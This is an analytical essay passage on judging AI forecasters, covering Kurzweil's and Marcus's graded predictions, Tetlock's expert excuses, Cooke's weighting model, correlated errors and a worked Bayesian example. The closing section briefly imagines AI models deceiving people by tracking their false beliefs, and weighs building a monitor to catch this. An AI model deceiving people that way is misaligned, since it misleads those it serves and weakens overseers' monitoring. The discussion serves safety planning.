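| Nine volunteers, 172 statements | True only | 27% |
| Luu | Luu's own reading | 7% |

Kurzweil's scores vary partly because graders divide up the text differently. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. The volunteers judged these as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction about roads earned half marks. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put Kurzweil's score at 10–20%.

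Wording matters just as much. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. A reader in 1999 who expected computers sewn into clothing would disagree. He was also lenient about dates. Nobody sold a translating telephone in June 2009, but translation apps were popular by December, and he argued that a forecast made for a decade shouldn't fail over a year or two. That seems fair for the telephone, but less fair as a general rule for forecasters grading themselves.

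Kurzweil has a reasonable complaint about his critics, too. One of them listed five failures and three successes and left out the rest.

Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for predictions this specific, but they could not work out what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. The gap between 42% and 86% led them to a more useful conclusion, which was to trust the trends in computing more than Kurzweil himself. His method of extending those trends had worked fairly well, but his self-assessment suggested that he was not learning from his mistakes. His next set of predictions did worse. When 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019, about half of their verdicts were "false" and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

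### Marcus's seven out of seven

Marcus made seven short predictions for 2024 and later announced that all seven had come true. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also graded them at Marcus's request. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described the year better. This is a good way to expose a prediction that could hardly fail, because its opposite looks absurd.

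| Marcus's prediction | Inverted version | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Little pressure to cut prices | 1 |
| Very little "moat", or protection from rivals | Leading companies have little to fear from rivals | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | 1 |
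| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest in American history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or a different number of winners | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of seven. Habryka said that four would also be defensible and that five would be a stretch.

Marcus called this uncharitable and objected most strongly to the zero for "no massive advance". He had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when, he said, practically everybody thought it was imminent, and it did not appear. One prediction market gives him some support. In January 2024 its traders put the chance of GPT-5 by the end of the year at 76%, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.58. Habryka replied that reasoning models such as o1 arrived in 2024 and were a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. Habryka was grading the phrase "no massive advance", while Marcus was grading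 the parenthesis that followed it.

Because of the parenthesis, Marcus's prediction could still count as correct if GPT-5 came out but was disappointing. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that it was "underwhelming", though "not a terrible model". If that had happened a year earlier, the grade for his prediction would have depended on who decided whether the model was disappointing.

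Inversion also has a weakness, because the grader decides what counts as the opposite of the prediction. Habryka turned "modest" adoption into a choice between almost none and one of the fastest adoptions ever, then chose the latter because every company was trying to use AI. Marcus replied that trying AI is not the same as adopting it, and several readers agreed. Neither could prove the other wrong because "modest" had no number attached to it.

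Marcus has since claimed perfect records on other sets of predictions. After the economist Tyler Cowen called him "always wrong", Marcus replied in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that all 25 of his predictions for 2025 still seemed to be on track.

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), a much larger attempt to grade Marcus, found a mixed record. It used AI models to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of his newsletter posts since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT then scored the claims separately against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and a further step reconciled the results. Marcus did best on claims about specific technical faults and worst on claims about the market. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations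 were rated supported, while 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble were rated contradicted.

No human checked the verdicts. Claude produced the main scores without recording its reasons or sources, as davegoldblatt admitted when a reader asked why it had marked a claim about Tesla's marketing as supported. The project also used language models to judge a critic of language models, who presumably wouldn't accept even their favourable verdicts.

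The choice of claims is a bigger problem. Among the claims marked as supported, one reader found "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", a remark about a flawed AI picture. A commentator who makes 90 safe remarks, all true, and ten bold forecasts, all false, would score 90%, but anyone who acted on the forecasts would have been wrong every time. Comparing the hallucination claims with the bubble claims is therefore more useful than any overall percentage, though the comparison also depends on Claude's unexplained verdicts.

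### Scorecards and a bet

Some forecasters set their grading rules in advance. The investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues end each annual *State of AI Report* with about ten predictions for the next year and grade them in the next edition without changing the wording. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point.

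How partial hits are counted matters much more for the 2025 forecasts. Two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the score is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit. It rises to 70% if they get full credit, as "essentially correct" predictions do in Kurzweil's count. Benaich and his colleagues publish a reason for every verdict, so a reader can apply a different rule. They also admit that forecasting nothing unusual would have scored well, and say they prefer bolder calls.

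Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, keeps the best-known skeptical scorecard. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Each prediction takes one of three forms (Brooks 2020). "BY" a year means it will happen by that year, "NET" means no earlier than that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050.

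A NET prediction can fail only if the event happens too soon. If Brooks says "no earlier than 2030" and the event happens in 2070, or never, he is still right. A skeptic who made only NET predictions, with distant enough dates, could be right almost every time while telling readers little about when anything would happen. Brooks often avoids this by giving both a NET and a BY date for the same event, so the prediction also fails if the event happens too late. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and later counted this as correct because large language models had taken off in 2023. They are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader would have left the prediction open.

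The AI Futures Project, which expects fast progress, reviewed *AI 2027*, its month-by-month scenario from April 2025 of how AI might surpass people. Early in 2026 the group estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. This estimate is more useful than a list of hits and misses because readers can use it to judge how far to push back the remaining dates. But the group graded its own scenario and chose which measures to include.

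A bet gives someone else a reason to object to how a prediction is graded. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to put the right objects in the right places. They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if a model got at least three of the five scenes exactly right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

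Three months later Alexander announced that he had won the bet, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Because Imagen avoided drawing people, he had substituted robots, and some of the details were debatable. Vitor and other readers objected, and Alexander withdrew the claim. By the 2025 deadline OpenAI's image generator could draw the scenes properly, and he won. He was right about the technology, but without an opponent he would have recorded the win almost three years early.

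Alexander has also made forecasts that his opponent gets to judge. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* quotes one that gives a 97% chance of a significantly better deep-learning language model before 2030, "by Gary Marcus' admission". That wording keeps Alexander from grading himself generously, but Marcus could deny him the win by stubbornly refusing to admit the improvement.

### How experts explain a miss

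Tetlock's long study of political experts found that the famous ones forecast worse. He also recorded how experts defended their failed predictions, and four of those defences turn up in arguments about AI. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists three in its summary of his book: the timing was off, it was a close call, or the expert had bad luck. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds a fourth, "I made the right mistake", meaning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

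- Off on timing: Benaich and his colleagues found that their misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked it as a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.
- Close call: OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Some people who discussed Marcus's score argued that the company had meant it to be GPT-5, so those who expected GPT-5 in 2024 had nearly been right.
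- Bad luck: someone who gives a forecast a 91% chance will sometimes lose. This is a good defence for one miss but a poor one for five out of ten.
- The right mistake: a safety researcher who warned of a danger that never appeared can say that false alarms cost less than disasters.

Alignment researchers should be most careful with the last defence, because it is often a sound reason to act. If a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as the burden of a precaution, the precaution is worth taking at a probability of 2%, provided it works. But that doesn't justify calling the probability 40%. When Tetlock adjusted his scores for experts who preferred one kind of error, the less accurate group still did worse.

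He also found a simple way to tell an explanation from an excuse, which is to see whether the expert would accept it from a rival. Experts often asked him to forgive their own near misses, but almost never a rival's. An engineer who says that driverless cars were merely late should be willing to say the same of a crash that a critic predicted and that hasn't happened yet.

Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. Before an event, he asked them how likely each outcome was if their own theory was right, and how likely if a rival theory was right. From those answers he could calculate how much they should change their minds under Bayes' rule once they knew the result. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives an event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, the odds on the expert's theory fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so the expert should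 now be only 57% sure of it.

*Expert Political Judgment* divides experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big one. Both groups changed their views too little after a surprise. Foxes made 59% of the change that their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs made 19%. In the invented example, a typical fox would end up at about 66% and a typical hedgehog at about 76%. By the end, forecasters who had begun confident in their own ability sounded like radical skeptics about whether anyone could forecast.

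These experts judged politics and economics, and nobody has repeated the measurement with AI researchers and their critics. Both camps include people who explain everything with one idea, either scaling or its limits, so Tetlock's result gives some reason to expect the same stubbornness in both.

### Moving the goalposts and moving the date

When a machine does something that seemed to need intelligence, people often decide that the task never needed it. This "AI effect" gives critics of AI an excuse that political experts lack. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with its slogan, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Brooks complained in 2002 that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people dismiss it as just a computation.

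Critics are sometimes right to dismiss a task after a machine masters it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After an early win by Deep Blue in 1996, he said that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realized that it didn't. He admitted that the machine had refuted his prediction, and lowering his opinion of chess was the right response to the evidence. Claiming that he had never thought chess mattered would have been an excuse.

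The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found something similar in experiments with members of the public. Participants who had read about advances in AI rated the traits that machines lack as more essential to being human than other participants did. These experiments measured a shift in what people value about themselves. There is only anecdotal evidence of how often professional critics redefine a task after losing an argument about it.

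Whether solving a task counts as intelligence rarely matters for safety. A model that finds flaws in a browser is just as dangerous if everyone agrees that it is only computing. A critic's original prediction that no model would find such flaws must still be graded as wrong.

Optimists move the date instead. A rough measure of how much they do so is:

slip rate = (new date − old date) / (time between the two forecasts)

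A rate of 0 means that the forecaster has not moved the date, and a rate of 1 means that the predicted wait has not become shorter. If Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 count as the same milestone, his date moved by 24 months in 28, a rate of about 0.9. Good's rate was 2, since his date for machines that improve or outdo their designers moved by 16 years in eight. He was becoming more cautious and said so, which is better than predicting a one-year wait every year.

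The excuse that "only the timing was off" can also be turned into a forecast that might fail. Readers of an assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 suggested two versions. If he is always ten years early, most of those predictions should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, most should be true by 2039. One reader gave the first version a 15% chance and the second 25%, which leaves a 60% chance that his errors fit neither pattern.

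A prediction can also come true late for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's reasoning. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote by 2019. One reader pointed out that both became true in 2020, but because of a pandemic, not better technology. The volunteers were told to judge the situation in 2019, so the change didn't count in his favour.

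### Who gets forgiven

The AI researchers of the 1960s had plenty of warning that their deadlines were slipping, but were angry with Dreyfus for pointing it out. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, recalled that he was the only member of MIT's AI community who would be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus. In 1967 Papert, who wrote the main rebuttal, arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against an MIT program called Mac Hack. The program won, and an AI newsletter celebrated. Dreyfus had reported two years earlier that the programs of the day played badly, so the game showed only that a newer program could beat him.

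Armstrong and colleagues quote the historian Daniel Crevier, who thought that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved perceptive, and that the field might have acted on them much earlier if he had been less aggressive. This is hard to test, since nobody knows what a more polite Dreyfus would have achieved. But insiders such as Bar-Hillel made some of the same points without comparing AI researchers to alchemists, and the field was slow to act on those too.

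Marcus gets a more mixed reception on the forums where alignment researchers argue. When Todd posted his check of Marcus's ChatGPT mistakes on LessWrong, one reader joked that if AI solved five of the six Millennium problems, Marcus would call it proof that deep learning had hit a wall. Another said that Marcus was often happy to correct an error if people pointed it out without attacking him, and a third had tried that several times and found him impossible. Todd was unsure afterwards that the post had been a good idea. In the discussion of Habryka's grades, one of the first commenters sided with Marcus on nearly every point. So the forum is not united against him, though nobody has checked whether it judges a critic's errors more harshly than its own members'.

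In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that the alignment community was too forgiving towards Yudkowsky. Many of its members gave great weight to his view that advanced AI would very probably kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel pointed out that Yudkowsky had made dramatic forecasts before. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considered both fairly clear misses. He called other cases more disputable, including Yudkowsky's confidence in 2008 that a single AI project might suddenly leap ahead without needing much computing power.

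One reply was that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the early forecasts and had disowned them long ago. He tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of "a different person". That is a good reason to give those forecasts less weight, and he did change his mind about a great deal. But Garfinkel was concerned about a habit of making confident predictions of imminent catastrophe from abstract arguments, and changing his opinion about nanotechnology doesn't show that Yudkowsky has dropped that habit.

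Defenders also objected that Garfinkel had collected Yudkowsky's misses and left out his hits, such as taking advanced AI seriously years before most academics did. They thought the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, had done no better, because Hanson expected progress to depend on many separate pieces of specialized knowledge. Garfinkel had selected the misses deliberately, to correct what he saw as Yudkowsky's one-sided reputation. A selective list can serve that purpose, but it can't be used to calculate how often his predictions were right.

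Yudkowsky did better on a later forecast. In a public wager on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, he put the chance at 16% or more, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put it at 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of at least 2, which is modest evidence, and it concerns mathematics and the speed of progress rather than extinction.

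### What "never" and "eventually" do to a tally

Even a perfectly fair grader can end up with a biased list. A prediction that AI will never do a task can be proven wrong at any time but can never be proven right, and the reverse is true of a prediction that AI will do it eventually.

Suppose critics name 100 tasks that AI will never do, and they are right about 80 of them. Over the years, AI systems do the other 20. Those 20 are the only settled cases, and the critics were wrong about all of them. Optimists who predicted that AI would do all 100 would look infallible on the same list, although they were wrong about 80. Lists of things that people once said machines could never do therefore can't show how often such claims fail.

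A prediction that AI will eventually do a task can lose support even without a deadline. Suppose that if the task is possible, AI has a 10% chance of managing it each year. The chance of ten years without success is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 100% if the task is impossible. Someone who initially thought the task was 50% likely to be possible should lower that to about 26% after ten years of failure. But this calculation requires a yearly chance of success, which optimists who say "eventually" seldom give.

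Critics also make "eventually" claims, which are hard to refute whichever side makes them because they set no deadline. Marcus has long expected the AI bubble to deflate, and he told Fortune that he thinks every day about the saying that markets can stay irrational for a very long time. He may be right, but a boom of any length would be consistent with his prediction. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in the 1970s, was still forecasting a crisis from overpopulation decades later.

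Lists of missed deadlines are lopsided in another way, because they leave out predictions that came true early. If five predicted events happen ten years late, five years late, on time, five years early and ten years early, the forecasters were right on average. A list of missed deadlines would include only the first two, and would suggest that people in the field are typically seven or eight years too optimistic. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 came true a year early, and it doesn't appear on such lists.

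Recent forecasts with distant dates have the opposite gap, because so far they can only be shown to have been too late. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so a forecast of 2035 for it was too late, but we won't know whether some other forecast of 2035 was too early until 2035 has passed. This exaggerates the impression that everyone underestimates AI. It doesn't explain the low forecasts for benchmarks in the tournaments, because those questions had fixed dates and the organizers scored them whether progress was fast or slow.

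These effects follow from logic, but their size has to be measured. Nobody has counted how many capabilities arrived earlier than predicted but are missing from the usual lists of failed AI forecasts, or how many claims that AI would "never" do something still stand.

### One grader for both camps

Luu has come closest to judging both camps by one standard. In 2022 he graded a group of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found them mostly wrong. He later graded Ed Zitron, a popular writer who argues that the AI industry is close to collapse. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu judged that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything and that Zitron's reasoning was about as good as the average futurist's. He thinks Zitron and Kurzweil, though they are on opposite sides, both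 respond to a failed prediction by making a similar one with a later date.

Neither man is typical of his camp. Zitron is a publicist and commentator rather than a linguist or philosopher, and Kurzweil is much bolder than most people who build AI. Luu knew whose predictions he was grading and had said for years that people underestimate how many jobs AI can do, though he disclosed this.

Journalists could also hold critics and executives to a common standard, but often don't. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* criticizes *Vanity Fair* for a friendly interview that included only one question about Zitron's failed predictions. He dismissed the question by saying he had learned a lot since 2024. This is one interview, and many technology executives have had equally easy ones.

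People have often cited Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding that experts' timelines for human-level AI were indistinguishable from non-experts' as evidence that expertise doesn't help with such predictions. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed with her. Their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the finding, giving nearly equal spreads of 26 and 27 years for the two groups, so those figures should not count for or against experts.

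Nobody appears to have graded insiders and outside critics blind, by the same rules. This would be difficult because a sentence such as "deep learning is hitting a wall" reveals its author's side even with the name removed. Habryka's inversions suggest a partial remedy. Half the graders could see each prediction as written and the other half could see its opposite, with the wording and deadline fixed beforehand. If a prediction and its opposite both passed, either the wording was too vague to grade or the graders were being generous to whichever version they saw.

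## Turning the record into weights

A reader with fair grades for two people's forecasts still has to decide how much more to trust the person with the better grades. The equal weight view doesn't help, because it applies only to people who are equally likely to be right. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a well-tested method called the "classical model". It turns experts' past accuracy into weights, and analysts have used it on questions about volcanoes, nuclear safety and food-borne disease.

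### Cooke's classical model

The experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, along with calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The true value should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the high one 95% of the time, so the low and high estimates enclose a 90% range. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formula:

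weight = calibration score × informativeness score

Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score, then scales the remaining weights so that they add up to one.

The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate it with ten questions, where about one true value should fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. The chance of three or more falling outside is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. The full score also checks whether the true values fall evenly on either side of the middle estimates, using this measure of mismatch:

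D = 2N × sum of [s × ln(s/p)]

N is the number of calibration questions. The three estimates divide the possible values into four intervals, and the sum runs over all four. For each interval, p is the share of true values that should fall there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and s is the share that did. A standard table for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts D into the calibration score. Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, and it roughly doubles when their width is halved.

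In an invented example, a critic and a lab researcher each forecast ten benchmark scores. Eight results fall inside the critic's 90% ranges, four on each side of the middle estimates, with one result above the ranges and one below. This gives the critic a D of 0.9 and a calibration score of 0.83. The researcher's ranges are half as wide, so the informativeness score is about twice the critic's. But only four results fall inside the ranges, with three above and three below, which makes D about 15 and the calibration score 0.002. Under Cooke's formula, the researcher gets less than half a percent of the weight, even before any cut-off, because the higher informativeness score doesn't make up for the poor calibration.

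The weights on real panels can be just as lopsided. Colson and Cooke describe nine scientists who estimated the damage that invasive species do to the Great Lakes. Two of them received all the weight, one 65% and the other 35%. The scientist with the most informative answers had a calibration score of about two in a billion. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration and an equally weighted one scored 0.04, but both were scored on the same 13 questions used to set the weights.

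### Comparison with equal weights

That overlap also made the early evidence for Cooke's model look stronger than it was. His weights beat equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, and judged the results by the same formula that had produced them.

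A fairer test sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and judges the result on the others. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) did this for 49 later studies, using about 80% of the questions to set the weights. Forecasts were still scored by multiplying calibration by informativeness, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since their average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who cares only about calibration therefore has little reason to switch from equal weights.

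Readers who want a single best estimate also gain less from performance weights than the 42 wins suggest. Cooke and colleagues found that the simplest method, averaging the experts' middle estimates, had a typical error 1.46 times that of combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times that of combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. In an earlier trial reported by Cooke (2008), the two kinds of weights did not differ significantly in how close the middle estimates came to the truth.

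Experts do seem to differ in skill. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if differences between experts were only luck. But measuring one person's skill takes far more questions than most panels ask. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, while many panels use about ten calibration questions.

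Weights therefore seem more useful for excluding bad forecasters than for ranking good ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly found that, in panels of AI models, simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

The calibration questions also have to come from the experts' own field, so a panel on AI would need questions about AI. According to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and their scores on these don't predict how well they do in their own field. Asking experts to rate each other doesn't work either, because their ratings follow experience and publications rather than accuracy.

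### Sixty-five to one

For the 2022 tournament, the available figures are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, so likelihood ratios are easier to use than Cooke's formula. Dividing the domain experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four AI questions gives:

(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the questions were independent, a reader who began with no preference between the two sets of forecasts should now put about 98% (65/66) of the weight on the experts' forecasts. The experts also thought all four results were unlikely, just less so, so this doesn't mean they were 65 times as accurate.

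But the questions were not independent, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. In the extreme case, nothing else mattered and the Olympiad gold medal required the fastest progress, so any future with the medal would also include the other three results. Each group's probability for all four would then equal its probability for the medal alone, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The combined ratio would be 3.7, and the neutral reader should put 79% of the weight on the experts' forecasts. The true ratio probably lies between 3.7 and 65. It may well be near the bottom of that range, since a forecaster who expected slow progress in 2022 would have given too low a probability on every question.

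Even the smaller ratio applies only to questions like these. On hydrogen prices, it would have put most of the weight on the climate experts, who were less accurate than the superforecasters.

The ratio may not last within AI either. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a later survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters at forecasting by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. If that is right, both groups were probably too cautious, and this time the superforecasters were closer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions,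 says that models haven't matched superforecasters in its own work, though it calls this a small sample.

The forecasts of 2022 were too low, but that isn't a good reason to correct every new forecast upwards. A large correction would have made most of the median benchmark forecasts for 2025 worse, going by the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### Correlated sources

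People can share a source of error just as questions can. If n people make equally large errors, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
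| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ten critics who repeat one argument might have a correlation of 0.9, and would then count for little more than one critic. Adding 90 more hardly helps, because the effective number of critics can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Two people with a correlation of 0.1 count for as much as ten with a correlation of 0.5, so a listener learns more from one person who works with different evidence than from another eight who have read the same sources.

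Here r is the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. Ten people who can all see that it is raining agree, but they aren't making a shared mistake. To estimate r, a listener can check whether the speakers erred in the same direction on past questions. Without such a record, the listener can ask each of them what would change their mind. If ten critics all name the same experiment, they are probably relying on the same argument.

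If ten employees report seeing the same internal result, that is good evidence that the result exists, because ten people are unlikely to misremember the same chart. But their agreement is hardly better evidence than one employee's word that the result means what they think it means, because a problem such as test questions leaking into the training data would mislead all ten.

Correlation can also distort the scores that Cooke's model depends on. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined a panel on political violence whose 21 calibration questions covered similar events in different regions and periods. An unexpected worldwide surge in violence would have made a forecaster miss many of them at once. Calleo's main estimate is that the 21 questions held about as much information as 11 independent ones, though other assumptions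 gave 8 to 15. By the simple formula, an average correlation of 0.05 makes 21 questions equivalent to 10.5 independent ones.

In Calleo's simulations, when questions were strongly linked, the usual score failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to fail 5%. Benchmark questions that all depend on the next big model would have the same problem. Correcting the scores made them fairer but didn't improve the combined forecasts, because most of the experts the usual score penalized were in fact poorly calibrated.

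The effective number of questions also roughly corrects the tournament's ratio of 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions count as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to 65^(1.6/4), or about 5. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 3. Both correlations are guesses, but the corrected ratios are close to those of the single questions.

When forecasters share much of their error, the choice of weights matters little. The economist Graham Elliott shows that the best weights can then be far from equal and still barely improve on a simple average. If every forecaster has overlooked the same new training method, no weighting of their forecasts will reveal it.

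### One disagreement worked through

The figures in this example are invented. The task is to read a new story in which a dozen characters learn things at different times, and say what each wrongly believes at the end. A cognitive scientist says language models cannot do this, because they predict text one piece at a time and keep no stable record of what each character knows. A researcher at an AI lab says they will do it within a year. The two agree that success means a public model correctly answering 80% of questions about newly written stories by a fixed date.

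The starting point is the trend in the best score, which rose from 20% to 40% over the past year. Scores can't exceed 100%, so it is better to extend the odds than the percentage. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. Another year at that rate gives odds of 16:9, or a score of 64%, which is short of 80%. If results on six of 20 earlier benchmarks beat this kind of extrapolation by enough to close such a gap, the prior probability of reaching 80% is 30%, or odds of 3:7.

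Each claim then gets a likelihood ratio for success by the deadline.

| Claim | Kind | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist: today's best model scores only 40% | Present failure | 1 | The trend already includes this |
| Scientist: models cannot do it, for the stated reason | Impossibility | 2/3 | Chance of hearing it is 50% if a model will succeed, 75% if not |
| Scientist: even a model that succeeded wouldn't understand the story | Understanding | 1 | It predicts nothing about the score |
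| Researcher: a model will do it within a year | Dated forecast | 3 | Chance of hearing it is 60% if a model will succeed, 20% if not |

The impossibility claim gets a modest ratio because models have overturned many such claims. It still gets some weight because the deadline is only a year away, and a scientist who is wrong about "never" can be right about this year. If the scientist and the researcher have separate evidence, the combined odds are:

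(3/7) × (2/3) × 3 = 6/7, or about 46%

Each of the next rows changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| The researcher only extended the public trend (ratio 1) | 22% |
| The researcher has tested an unreleased model on the task (ratio 8) | 70% |
| The scientist would have said the same whatever the evidence (ratio 1) | 56% |
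| The scientist's reason correctly predicts a new test (ratio 1/3) | 30% |
| The prior is 15% | 26% |
| The prior is 50% | 67% |
| Ten of the researcher's colleagues agree, treated as independent | Over 99.9% |
| The same ten, with the researcher among them and r = 0.9 | 49% |

A fair summary would be "about 45%, though reasonable assumptions give anything from 20% to 70%". The estimates differ most depending on what the researcher has seen, so the most useful next step is to ask whether the forecast comes from a test or from the public trend. If the scientist's reason is right, accuracy should fall sharply as characters are added, even if the story stays the same length. Anyone with access to a current model can check that in an afternoon. The row that treats ten colleagues as independent shows how wrong the estimate can be when a reader just counts the people who agree.

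If the two also state probabilities, the outcome will help readers weigh their next disagreement. Suppose the researcher says 80% and the scientist says 10%. Success would favour the researcher's forecast by 8 to 1 (80/10), and failure would favour the scientist's by 4.5 to 1 (90/20). Either ratio comes from a single question, so it should not decide who is right about driverless cars.

### Belief and action

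To act on a 46% chance of success, an alignment researcher also needs to know how much harm each mistake would do. A model that can track what a dozen people wrongly believe could deceive them more effectively, so one safety team is considering building a monitor to catch this. To continue with invented figures, the monitor takes ten weeks of work. If models gain the ability, the damage equals 200 weeks of work without the monitor and 40 with it.

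| Choice | Cost if the ability arrives | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build the monitor | 50 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Wait | 200 weeks | 0 |

If p is the probability that the ability arrives, the team loses 10 + 40p weeks on average by building the monitor and 200p weeks by waiting. Building loses less time whenever p is above 10/160, or about 6%. The team should therefore build the monitor at 46%, and also at 22% or 70%, so it doesn't need to settle the argument between the scientist and the researcher before it starts.

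Another team wants to use the same ability to read long records of conversations between AI agents and work out which agents were deceiving the others. Relying on a model for this would save the team five weeks if it works, but the deceptions it misses would set the team back 95 weeks if it doesn't. Relying on it is therefore worthwhile only if the team is more than 95% sure that it works. At 46%, the first team should prepare for the ability and the second should not depend on it, even if they agree completely about the evidence.

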